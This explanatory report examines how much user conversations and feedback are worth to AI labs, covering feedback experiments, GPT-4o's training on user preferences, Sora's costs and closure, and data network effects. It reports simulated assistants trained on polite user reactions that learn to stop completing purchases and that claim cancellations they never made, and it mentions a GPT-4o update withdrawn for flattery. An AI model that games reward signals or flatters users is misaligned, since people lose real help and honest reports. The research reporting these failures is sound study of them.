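| Rewrites made without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites made with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Scores from a general reward model | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Scores from a reward model that sees the user's profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

User feedback added 5.7 points on requests from real users but only about one point on each of the standard tests. A general reward model, which had no information about individual users, did far better on the standard tests. The feedback seems mainly to have fitted the model to particular people's preferences. When Jin and colleagues also gave the models a summary of each user's earlier chats, the feedback's advantage grew to 7.6 points.

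Users differ in the kind of answers they prefer. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted long, informative replies and 36% wanted short ones. A lab that trains a single model on everyone's average preference will please the largest group and annoy many of the others.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8% using simulated users. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions from a mathematics dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and turned those marks into comments, such as one saying that step 3 seemed to contain an error. The experiment shows that a model can become more capable by learning from comments that identify errors, but an ordinary user who asks for help with an equation often can't say which step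 is wrong.

### When a user thanks the model for failing

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from users who may be polite, confused or wrong. Very small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The users were simulated, and some of the 127 runs covered a year.

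In one set of experiments, the model shopped in an online store. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. A model that judged its own work reached 55 in the first week and fell to 27 by the end of the second. Kongsilp ran a similar version, which also received the user's comments, for a year, and its score never recovered.

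Another version used a separate model to judge success from the user's reaction. One simulated user asked for size 6.5 loafers under $60, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The separate model rated this a complete success. Three of the five runs in this version trained on such farewells on the first night, and by the next day the models had learned not to buy anything and their scores had dropped to between 0 and 3 points.

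Kongsilp then built a stricter reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs did nearly as well as the true-outcome version for two weeks, but declined to between 9 and 22 points by day 60, even though few of their lessons were wrong. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome version, but Kongsilp didn't establish whether this caused the decline.

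The strict reader failed for a different reason in simulated customer service. Customers couldn't see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the assistant for cancelling flights it hadn't cancelled. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its success rate, to 13%, because most of the successful examples came from one type of task and the model got worse at the others.

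These models are tiny, and a large one wouldn't necessarily collapse after a little bad training. Even in the successful shopping runs, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase, and the products they chose were no better than before. But the problem of the thankful customer doesn't depend on the model's size, because a user's reaction can't contain information the user doesn't have.

This also helps reconcile the other experiments. Users know what they meant and whether they like an answer, so their feedback is good for repairing a reply and fitting a model to their tastes. But they often don't know whether a proof, a diagnosis or a database entry is correct. Training on their reactions is most likely to help when the user could see whether the model had succeeded and the lab removes reactions that reflect only one person's wishes.

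### GPT-4o and the public ranking

OpenAI has tried learning from users' preferences on a far larger scale. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman told employees in late 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Low (2025) posted a fuller copy of the article, titled *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, which describes how the company had used those signals before.

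ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. According to people who worked on training, it did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal for GPT-4o, the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2024. Employees called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily this way showed little improvement on its internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. They did much better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where OpenAI entered one anonymously. LM Arena ranks models by which of two answers visitors prefer, so it tests almost exactly what LUPO trains. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

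The Journal's account is the closest thing to a direct answer from a frontier lab. It suggests that the data made GPT-4o better liked but not much better at difficult problems. However, the account comes from unnamed employees, and no published scores support it. The Journal also doesn't describe a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without users' choices.

The result depends more on what users' choices measure than on how little information they contain. Someone choosing between two explanations of a physics problem may pick the clearer one, and both may be wrong. Five million choices a day carry at most five million bits, or about 600 kilobytes, roughly the size of one photograph. But that can't fully explain the result, because a checker that marks a mathematical answer right or wrong also supplies at most one bit per answer, and reasoning models have learned a great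 deal from such marks.

OpenAI kept using the signals in later updates, including one in April 2025 that it withdrew for excessive flattery. It says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence. In his memo, Altman nevertheless gave topping LM Arena as an example of what better use of the signals should achieve.

### What preference data is worth

The Journal relied on recollections, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, measured the effect of training on user data. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several mixtures of data, keeping the total amount fixed and varying the share from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests drawn from the same site, and compared its answers with those of a small Llama model.

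The model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data in its training mixture, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% over no Arena data. It didn't improve on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

This fits the account of GPT-4o. Training on data from a site where people compare answers greatly improves how a model does with that site's users, but improves its knowledge much less. The gain is large partly because the test resembled the training data, and an AI judge picked the winners, so some of the improvement may be in style.

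Singh and colleagues were worried about unequal access to Arena data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. LM Arena has since made access easier. In July 2025, it released 140,000 recent conversations with people's votes, which anyone can download, and it later began selling evaluations by its community to companies. A lab without a popular chatbot can therefore get some preference data, but a public release will become outdated and won't show how the lab's latest model behaves with its customers.

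### Other ways to make a model more capable

OpenAI took another route to better reasoning with o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in preview in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which makes them better at difficult tasks but slower and more expensive. Many people who want help drafting an email would rather have a quick reply, so the more capable model may be less popular.

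A lab can train a reasoning model on tasks with checkable answers by rewarding attempts that match a known answer or pass a test. Cursor scored Composer's attempts in simulated coding sessions in a similar way. In 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek used this method to produce R1-Zero. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek needed problems with known answers for this training, but it didn't need users. The method is harder to apply to a letter of condolence, because nobody can write a reliable test for one.

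**Synthetic data**, which is data a model generates, can replace many of the answers people would otherwise write. Grok 4.5 generated data for its successor, and Mistral's jump on WildBench came from GPT-4o-mini's replies. But a model may not detect its own weaknesses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback contains information a model couldn't get by imitating another model or repeatedly revising its own work, because it misjudges answers to the same problems it gets wrong.

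Paid experts can assess things that a user can't. A client may thank a chatbot for a contract with a dangerous clause, but a lawyer would object. Jin and colleagues' improvement in reasoning depended on people who had marked mathematical solutions step by step. Experts are expensive, and they can tire or disagree, but Airbnb's experience with 40 support staff suggests that a lab may not need many.

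**Better algorithms** make a lab's data more valuable. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, training the model to prefer good replies over bad ones worked better than training it to imitate the good ones from the same conversations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test new methods.

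Kaplan's statement doesn't isolate the contribution of user data, and an algorithm for learning from conversations would also count as algorithmic progress. But if user data were the main reason frontier models had become more capable, it would probably feature more prominently in such accounts. Anthropic also has a direct interest in how people explain its progress, so the statement is only moderate evidence.

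### Where users are hard to replace

A lab could probably do without its users' conversations for mathematics, much of programming and factual knowledge, because the alternatives are good enough. The alternatives are much weaker for tasks where success depends on the person using the model.

Personal taste is the clearest case, because no answer key can show whether someone wants a blunt reply or a gentle one, and an expert can only guess. The same is true of long conversations in which people change their minds, give incomplete instructions, or realise what they want only after seeing something else. A lab can simulate these users, but it has to decide in advance how they behave. Whether Kongsilp's runs collapsed depended partly on how politely the simulated shoppers responded to disappointment.

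Users also know about outcomes that the lab can't see, such as whether a recipe worked, whether a landlord replied to a letter, or whether a spreadsheet made sense to colleagues. This information could make a model more capable in practice, and it is hard to buy. Most of it never reaches the lab, because people rarely return to a chat to report what happened. Personal agents may record more of it, since they can have access to the landlord's reply when it arrives.

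These gains don't necessarily require a billion users. Jin and colleagues used conversations from 1,268 people. When they trained on the same amount of data from only 10 people, the model did worse, so variety helped. But a company could recruit 1,268 people in an afternoon, at least for tasks that don't require them to share their private lives.

The amount of user data matters more for languages with little text online. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023. If a million Uzbek speakers wrote as much as the average user did in mid-2025, they would produce about 130 billion tokens a year at 100 tokens per message. That may well exceed the usable Uzbek text on the public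 web, and it would include everyday speech, slang and local problems that formal writing leaves out. A model trained on those conversations could be more capable for Uzbek speakers because it would understand more of what they said.

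## What does a surge in use cost, and what does it earn?

The Uzbek speakers' conversations would cost OpenAI something, because it would have to answer every message. Each answer takes time on GPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI models, and that time cannot be used for anyone else's request.

A surge in use cost earlier software companies much less. When a joke spread on a social network, the company mostly sent out copies of something that already existed, so each additional viewer cost it very little. An image generator has to make a new picture for everyone who asks. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) draws the same contrast: "AI isn't like social media, where scaling is cheap."

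How much the lab gives up depends on how busy its chips are. If they would otherwise sit idle, generating a portrait costs little more than the electricity. Friar writes that OpenAI's capacity sometimes exceeds use and sometimes falls short of it. A viral surge is likely to cause a shortfall, because users arrive within days and data centres take years to build. OpenAI delayed free access to its image generator in March 2025 because of such a shortfall.

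### When a surge pays

A surge in use pays for itself if

D + R + F > C + O

where each term counts only what the surge itself caused:

- **D, the data**, is worth whatever the resulting improvement is worth to the lab, or the price of equally good data from elsewhere if that is lower.
- **R, retained users**, is the future profit from people who came because of the surge and stayed, after the cost of serving them.
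- **F, easier fundraising**, is the extra money or the better terms that investors offer because of the growth.
- **C, the cost of serving the surge**, covers chips, electricity, moderation and any legal trouble.
- **O, displaced computing**, is what the same chips would have produced in their best other use, beyond what they cost to run. Counting their full output would charge the lab for the chips twice.

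No lab publishes all five numbers, but some of them can be estimated.

### The price of a judgement

A lab can ask either a user or a paid annotator to choose between two outputs. If the annotator works from the user's logged request, the lab has to generate one more output than the user asked for in both cases, but it also has to pay the annotator. The user's choice is therefore always cheaper, provided the user answers.

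Many users who are shown two outputs won't choose between them. If the extra output costs *g* and a share *p* of users choose, each user judgement costs *g*/*p*. An annotator's judgement costs *g* + *w*, where *w* is the annotator's wage for the time it takes. User judgements are therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *w*).

| What is compared | One extra output | Annotator's time | Share of users who must answer for users to be cheaper |
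|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer | $0.008 | $0.67 | 1.2% |
| Image | $0.039 | $0.17 | 19% |
| Ten-second video | $1.30 | $0.33 | 80% |

These are estimates. The text price is based on a conversation of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for it, according to the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). The image price is what Google charged developers for a Nano Banana picture in 2025. The video figure is an outside analyst's estimate for OpenAI's Sora. The annotation figures are based on an assumed cost of $20 an hour, with two minutes for text, 30 seconds for images and a minute for video.

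For text, collecting choices from users costs much less than paying annotators. Five million choices a day would cost OpenAI about $40,000 if everyone responded and $400,000 if one person in ten did, while the same number from annotators would cost about $3.4 million. That doesn't mean the choices are worth $3.4 million a day, because a lab paying annotators would collect far fewer than five million. Generating the extra answer costs a tenth as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the series.

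The advantage almost disappears with video. If one user in ten chose between two clips, each judgement would cost $13, while an annotator would supply it for $1.63. A video app can learn more cheaply by showing one clip to many people and recording who likes it or copies the idea. A $1.30 clip with a thousand viewers costs about a tenth of a cent per viewer. But viewers' reactions mostly show whether a clip is entertaining. Viewers didn't write the prompt, so they can't say whether the clip is what its maker wanted.

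### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI released its video app and a new model, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025. People could put themselves into short generated videos and share them in a feed. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) also described a research aim, saying that models able to simulate the world would be critical for training AI that understands it.

The app was at first invitation-only and limited to iPhones. It still reached the top of Apple's App Store and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. OpenAI hoped the app would start a new kind of social network.

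Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reports monthly download estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures. Downloads rose from 2.5 million in October to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. The widely quoted 45% fall covers only December to January. From the November peak to January, downloads fell by more than 60%.

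Many people who already had Sora stopped using it, so continued use didn't make up for the fall in downloads. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the number of users rose to about a million and then fell to around 500,000. People had downloaded the app about 9.6 million times by the end of January.

Sora also earned very little. The research firm Sensor Tower put its worldwide in-app revenue at $1.4 million, against $1.9 billion for ChatGPT over the same period, according to AI Magazine's *Why is OpenAI Scrapping its AI Video Platform Sora?* The in-app figure understates Sora's contribution because most of its revenue came through ChatGPT subscriptions that included it, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed for the videos.

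On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April. The API, which developers used to build Sora into their own products, was due to close on 24 September.

OpenAI's stated reason was computing power. It told CNN (2026) that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, and that the Sora team would continue world simulation research to advance robotics. According to Business Today (2026), Altman said OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute" on automated researchers and companies. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, he compared the decision to the GPT-3 period, when OpenAI dropped several projects that were working well, including robotics.

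Press reports add less flattering reasons. The Journal's investigation described copyright problems, worry inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage its brand, and competition from Anthropic in coding. Axios suggested that OpenAI also wanted to remove the legal risk before going public. These reasons are broadly consistent with the official explanation, since they concern what the chips could earn elsewhere and the app's other costs. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had moved Sora's computing power to a new model, code-named Spud, before it announced the closure.

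### Where the $15 million a day comes from

In the autumn of 2025, Forbes published an estimate that Sora cost OpenAI $15 million a day. OpenAI didn't supply the figure. Many accounts repeat it, and *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026) states it as a fact.

Forbes started from an estimate of about $1.30 per ten-second Sora clip by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald. He assumed that a clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time and that a GPU rented for just under $2 an hour, according to a Forbes video on Dailymotion. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis called the figure reasonable but said it depended on which Sora models people used. OpenAI was charging developers $1 for a ten-second clip from the standard model and $3 for one from the better model, so $1.30 is at least in the right range.

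The larger uncertainty is the number of clips. At $1.30 each, $15 million pays for about 11.5 million clips a day. If the app never had more than about a million daily users, they would have had to average more than 11 clips each per day. This was possible, since users could make 30 free videos a day in October 2025, but most people open a video app to watch videos.

The number of chips needed is another reason for doubt. At 40 minutes of GPU time per clip, making 11.5 million clips a day would keep about 320,000 GPUs busy around the clock. If each GPU, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, together they need about 0.45 gigawatts. Friar puts OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025 at about 1.9 gigawatts, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI gave nearly a quarter of that to one app.

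The Journal's figure is far lower, a loss of "roughly a million dollars a day, according to a person familiar with the matter", as quoted by Kotaku. By the same arithmetic, a million dollars a day pays for about 770,000 clips, which would use less than 2% of OpenAI's capacity. The two figures may describe different months. The Journal's figure also subtracts revenue from cost, but Sora's revenue was too small to explain the difference. One unnamed insider is weak evidence, but better than a calculation by outsiders. At a million dollars a day, the loss over the 175 days from launch to the closure announcement would be $175 million.

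Even at the lower figure, OpenAI could not afford to give away unlimited videos. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports that Bill Peebles, who led Sora, admitted in October 2025 that OpenAI had too few GPUs for all the free videos. OpenAI sold ten extra videos for about $4, or 40 cents each, less than a third of Mathivanan's estimated cost. By the time Sora closed, the free allowance had fallen to about five videos a day.

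### What the closure says about Sora's data

ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026) reports that the closure led some people to wonder whether the app, which had invited users to upload their own faces, had been "an elaborate data grab". The article instead attributes the closure to Sora losing money and having few users. An app that loses money can still be a data grab, so the losses don't settle what OpenAI intended. OpenAI did have permission to use the data, because it lists Sora beside ChatGPT among the services for individuals covered by its training policy.

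The test gives an upper limit on what the data was worth to OpenAI by March 2026. If the app was losing $1 million a day, OpenAI must have valued everything else it got from Sora, including the data and the publicity, at less than that loss plus whatever more the freed chips could earn. With 500,000 users, the loss alone comes to $2 per user per day. This limit is loose enough that OpenAI could have valued the training data from each user at $1 a day and still been right to close the app.

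OpenAI's treatment of the data is more revealing. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promises to permanently delete any data associated with a person's use of Sora after the export period ends. It would be unlikely to volunteer this if it saw the logs as a lasting asset for its robotics research. OpenAI also closed the consumer app five months before the API, although by default it could train only on the app's data. Developers need more notice than casual users, so I wouldn't put much weight on the order, but a company mainly after data would have closed the API first.

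The promise has limits, since deleting logs doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The earliest data is usually the most useful, so OpenAI may have got most of the benefit in the first weeks, while the app was still growing. By March OpenAI also had less use for new feedback, because it had cancelled the video model that the Sora team proposed for ChatGPT over the cost of training.

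The continuing research doesn't show that the clips were valuable either. A model that simulates the physical world needs to learn how real objects move, and Sora's users mostly left behind videos made by a model, including its mistakes. OpenAI looked elsewhere for real footage. Its deal with Disney would have let it train on Disney's films, but the deal collapsed with the closure before any money changed hands. Asplund points out that Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, which had overtaken OpenAI in video, each own a large video platform where people upload their own recordings. Those recordings are probably much better for training a video model than a feed of generated clips.

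Sora may return without its app. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a plan to revive the model. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) reports that Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa founded a new company that would adapt the model for filmmakers and give OpenAI shares in return. The two sides had not decided whether the company would get the model's weights.

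### The compute flywheel in practice

Sora brought in users but took up chips, and the compute flywheel depends on both. OpenAI (2026) again attributed its growth to this flywheel when it raised $122 billion in March 2026.

Friar supports this with three years of figures. OpenAI had annualised revenue of $2 billion on 0.2 gigawatts of computing in 2023, $6 billion on 0.6 gigawatts in 2024, and more than $20 billion on about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. The figures don't show which caused which, since a company with more revenue can also rent more chips. But Friar believes that more computing power would have brought in customers and revenue faster. If so, a viral feature that tied up chips in those years without bringing in paying customers cost OpenAI revenue and slowed its growth.

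User data plays a small part in later versions of the account. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that adoption brings in revenue, "real-world feedback" and a clearer view of demand. Friar (2026) similarly says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that better products generate "more demand, usage, and learning". According to the July post, use shows where customers find value and where they get stuck, which helps shape research. That sounds more like deciding what to build than training on logs, although it doesn't rule out training.

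Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. At the time of the March funding round, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 users. OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month, with more than 40% coming from business customers. Consumers therefore brought in at most about $14.4 billion a year, or $16 per weekly user.

We can use that figure to compare the value of retained users with the cost of a surge. Suppose a feature attracts a million new people, each makes five outputs, and 10% of them (an invented rate) stay for a year and bring in the average revenue.

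- If the outputs are images at $0.039 each, the surge costs about $195,000 and the people who stay bring in $1.6 million. It pays even without any data, as long as serving each of them for the year costs less than about $14.
- If the outputs are videos at $1.30 each, the surge costs $6.5 million. Around 41% of the newcomers would have to stay just for revenue to match that cost, before OpenAI had paid for anything else they did.

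This may explain better than any difference in their data why OpenAI kept its image generator and closed its video app. The average could be too high for people who come for a craze, because they are perhaps less likely to subscribe than people who come for help at work.

Advertising could raise the value of users who never subscribe. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached an annualised $100 million in under six weeks, but that was only about 0.4% of revenue. By September, Friar (2026) was describing free access as "supported by advertising" in *The Work Now Within Reach*. She also argues that people who know ChatGPT from home bring it to work, so a free user may lead to a business contract that isn't counted in the $16.

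But more users don't reliably mean more sales. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, as Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. OpenAI also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had trouble keeping subscribers.

User counts can still be worth a lot in fundraising. The March round valued OpenAI at $852 billion including the new money, so investors got about 14.3% of the company for their $122 billion. If user growth had raised the value before the investment by 1%, the existing owners would have kept shares worth about $1 billion more, almost six times Sora's estimated loss over its 175 days.

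It is very hard to credit a single feature with that 1%. Sora had a million users at its peak, about a thousandth as many as ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced Sora's closure one week before it announced the funding. Axios interpreted the retreat from consumer products as an attempt to impress investors. By then, a popular feature that lost money may have made fundraising harder.

### Free access in return for data

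A viral feature brings in data, publicity and new customers together, so it is hard to put a price on the data alone. Some offers come closer to stating that price.

In 2025 OpenAI gave developers free use of its API if they agreed to share their prompts and the model's outputs for training. The largest allowance was a million tokens a day on its main models and ten million on the smaller ones. GPT-4.1, one of the main models, then cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. With two input tokens for every output token, a million tokens would have cost a developer $4. If an exchange used 1,500 tokens, OpenAI was giving away about 0.6 cents of API use for each one.

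The offer is unusually clear evidence that OpenAI was willing to pay something for ordinary usage data, because these developers were already customers and had to share their data to accept. But 0.6 cents is about a hundredth of the annotator's wage for one text comparison, and OpenAI paid in computing time, which cost it less than the list price. Developers with valuable secrets were also the least likely to accept, so the price is for the data that people minded sharing least.

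Google's free tier for developers works similarly. In 2025, its terms allowed Google to improve its products using data that developers sent through the free version of the Gemini API, but not the paid version. In the European Union, Britain and Switzerland, the paid version's data terms also applied to free use. Google still offered free access there, so attracting developers must have been worth much of the cost even without the data.

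Labs also test unreleased models by offering them free under false names. In April 2025 a free model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Users were told that their prompts and the model's replies would be logged. The model later turned out to be an early version of GPT-4.1. At GPT-4.1's later price, a billion tokens of this use was worth about $4,000. The lab gives up that money more for a test than for training data, and it is very little to pay for learning how a model behaves with real programmers before launch, when the lab can still fix it.

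The national offers are much bigger. From November 2025, OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription that normally cost 399 rupees a month. Google gave customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 months of a Gemini plan, which it valued at 35,100 rupees, or about $400.

A year of ChatGPT Go costs about $54 at full price, but most people who got it free would never have subscribed. If one in twenty would have, OpenAI gave up about $2.70 in revenue per person and paid for any extra use. In return, it got conversations it could train on by default and a chance to turn these users into paying customers. The data can account for only a small share of that $2.70 unless OpenAI expected very few users to stay and pay.

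In November 2025, OpenAI made a comparable offer to American schoolteachers, giving them a free version of ChatGPT until June 2027, but said it would not train on their conversations by default. Teachers are unusually attractive customers because they may bring in schools and pupils, but the offer still shows that OpenAI will give away more than a year of service when it expects little or no training data in return.

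## Does having more users keep the leading labs ahead?

ChatGPT has had more users than any other chatbot since soon after its release in November 2022. If user data kept the leading lab ahead, catching up with OpenAI should have become harder every year. Well before ChatGPT existed, economists were debating whether data has this effect, mostly with Google Search in mind.

### Varian's doubts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, Varian (2019) argues that data has decreasing returns, like any other input. A program that identifies dog breeds gets more accurate with more training pictures, but each extra batch helps less. In ImageNet, an image recognition competition, the winners' error rate fell for several years although the number of training images stayed the same. Varian attributes this to better algorithms, hardware and expertise.

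Varian also objects to the phrase "data network effects". A telephone network becomes more useful to each customer more or less automatically as other people join, but data improves a product only if the company invests in learning from it. In his experience, companies lack the skills for this more often than the resources. He calls this learning by doing, the same process that makes a factory cheaper to run as its workers gain experience.

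Varian was Google's chief economist, so he had a professional interest in these conclusions, and they don't rule out a large advantage. ImageNet shows that models can improve without more data, but more data might have improved them further. Varian's own rule of thumb for learning by doing is that unit costs fall by 10% to 25% each time output doubles. If a chatbot's errors fell that fast with each doubling of its users, a chatbot with eight times as many users as its rival would make 27% to 58% fewer errors.

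In a reply to Varian, the Yale economist Chevalier accepts that data may well have decreasing returns but can imagine cases in which owning it exclusively gives an incumbent "a nearly insurmountable advantage". Much depends on whether rivals can get equivalent data. Varian lists several ways to acquire data without offering a popular service, including buying it and generating it by computer.

### When learning from users gives a lasting lead

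*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Learning across users means that data from some customers improves the product for all of them. For example, Google Maps predicts traffic better for everyone as more people drive with it. Learning about one user improves the product only for that user, as when a smart thermostat adapts to one household.

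In one economic model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in each period. Each product has a basic value that doesn't depend on data, plus extra value that grows with the number of customers the company has served, up to a limit. Customers buy whichever product offers more for its price. Because serving customers now improves the product later, both companies may sell below cost to win them.

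With learning across users, the entrant wins if its basic value exceeds the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^t × [f_I(n_I + t) − f_E(n_E + t)]

The sum covers the current period, *t* = 0, and every later one. The functions *f_I* and *f_E* give the extra value that the incumbent and the entrant have learned to provide, and *n_I* and *n_E* are the numbers of periods in which each has already served customers. δ is what a dollar earned next period is worth now. The formula compares everything each company would learn if it won every period from now on, so today's gap in data is only part of the comparison.

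Suppose the extra value from learning rises by 1 point a period up to 10, the incumbent has reached 10, and the entrant has no data. If δ is 0.9, Δ is about 4.1. The entrant starts 10 points behind but can win with a basic product only 4.1 points better, because it will accept early losses for later profits. If it also learns twice as much from each period's customers, up to 20 points, Δ falls to −1.7, and the entrant can win with a slightly worse basic product.

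Free products protect the incumbent better than paid ones. If both companies must charge nothing, the entrant can't compensate customers for using a worse product while it learns, so it has to make up the whole current gap, 10 points in this example. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so this version of the model may fit chatbots better. However, a lab can still attract people by giving away a more expensive plan, as Google and OpenAI did in India.

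When a lab leads because data from some users improves its product for others, the lead lasts as long as more data still improves the product and rivals can't get similar data or learn faster from the data they have. The lead shrinks as the competing products approach the same limit on quality.

Learning about one user gives that person a reason to stay but doesn't help the company win new users. The company keeps its advantage with that customer as long as the product keeps learning about them and they can't take that knowledge elsewhere. In Hagiu and Wright's model, customers foresee this lock-in and demand a better price before they commit, so the winning company earns less than it would from learning across users. People who try a chatbot during a craze probably don't think that far ahead. Someone who made one Ghibli portrait loses almost nothing by switching to Gemini, but someone who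 has used Muse for a year would lose the information it has gathered about their family, habits and unfinished plans.

Real network effects can appear when a product learns from both a user's own data and other users' data. A user who will find it hard to leave later wants to join the product that others will join, because the others' data will improve it. Hagiu and Wright think this probably happens in Google Search, even though trying Bing is free. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they add that data network effects are usually weaker than standard ones and less likely to lock customers in.

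### What ten times the data might be worth

Whether having more users keeps a lab ahead depends heavily on the shape of the learning curve, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to N^−a, where *N* is the amount of useful data and *a* is how quickly the model learns from it. The exponents below are invented for illustration.

| Exponent *a* | Reduction in errors from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the errors |
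|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | About a million times as much |
| 0.1 | 21% | About 1,000 times as much |
| 0.2 | 37% | 32 times as much |

With an exponent of 0.1, a lab with a tenth of the leader's data might get 10 answers in 100 wrong where the leader gets about 8 wrong. Some users would notice the difference. But the smaller lab could close the gap with any improvement that cut its errors by 21%, such as a better training method. The leader would need ten times its current data to get the same reduction from data alone.

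Interaction data becomes less useful as models change, which the calculation so far leaves out. This ageing removes the advantage of having started early, but not the advantage of having more users now. Suppose data loses half its remaining value each month. A lab that collects 10 units a month then has a useful stock of about 20 units, however long it has been collecting. A newcomer with an equally large audience would reach 87.5% of that stock in three months and make only about 1.3% more errors than the established lab. A newcomer with a tenth of the audience would still make about 26% more errors, even after ten years.

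A viral feature gives a lab a lasting advantage only if many of the feature's users stay. If the feature triples the data the lab collects in one month, the lab's stock of useful data doubles from 20 to 40 units and errors fall by 6.7%. Three months later, if use has returned to normal, errors are only 1.2% lower than they would have been without the surge.

### Evidence from web search

Search engines offer the best evidence on user data and competition because they have learned from clicks for decades. When most people who search for a phrase choose the third result, the engine can move that result up. It is hard to separate the effect of the data from the effect of a better algorithm, since Google may have both more data and a better algorithm.

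*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of the amount of click data on search results. The researchers worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz ran its algorithm on a sample of 5,000 queries by German users, first with all of its click data and then with 11 smaller amounts, down to 0.1%, keeping everything else the same. The researchers also collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries, and had people rate the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

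For popular queries, the small search engine Cliqz did about as well as Google, and it needed only a fifth of its click data to reach its best quality. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its click data. People typed each of these rare queries about once a week, but together they made up 74% of searches. A small engine can therefore match Google on popular queries and still give worse results for most searches.

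The way the researchers removed data may exaggerate its value for rare queries. They multiplied the number of clicks on each result by the share of data they were keeping and rounded down. A result with a single click therefore disappeared as soon as they removed any data, whereas a random half of the data would have kept about half of such results. But they also give reasons to think their estimates are too low, including that Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data. The comparison with Google, which doesn't depend on the rounding, also shows a gap on rare queries, although Google's better algorithm may explain some of it.

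Klein and colleagues also summarise other studies with similar findings. A 2017 study by He and colleagues of several hundred billion searches on two large search engines found that people clicked the top result more often when the engine had seen more past searches, but with diminishing returns. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found in data from Yahoo that search quality improved with more data, and improved faster when the engine could also track individual users. Learning about one person can therefore speed up learning across users.

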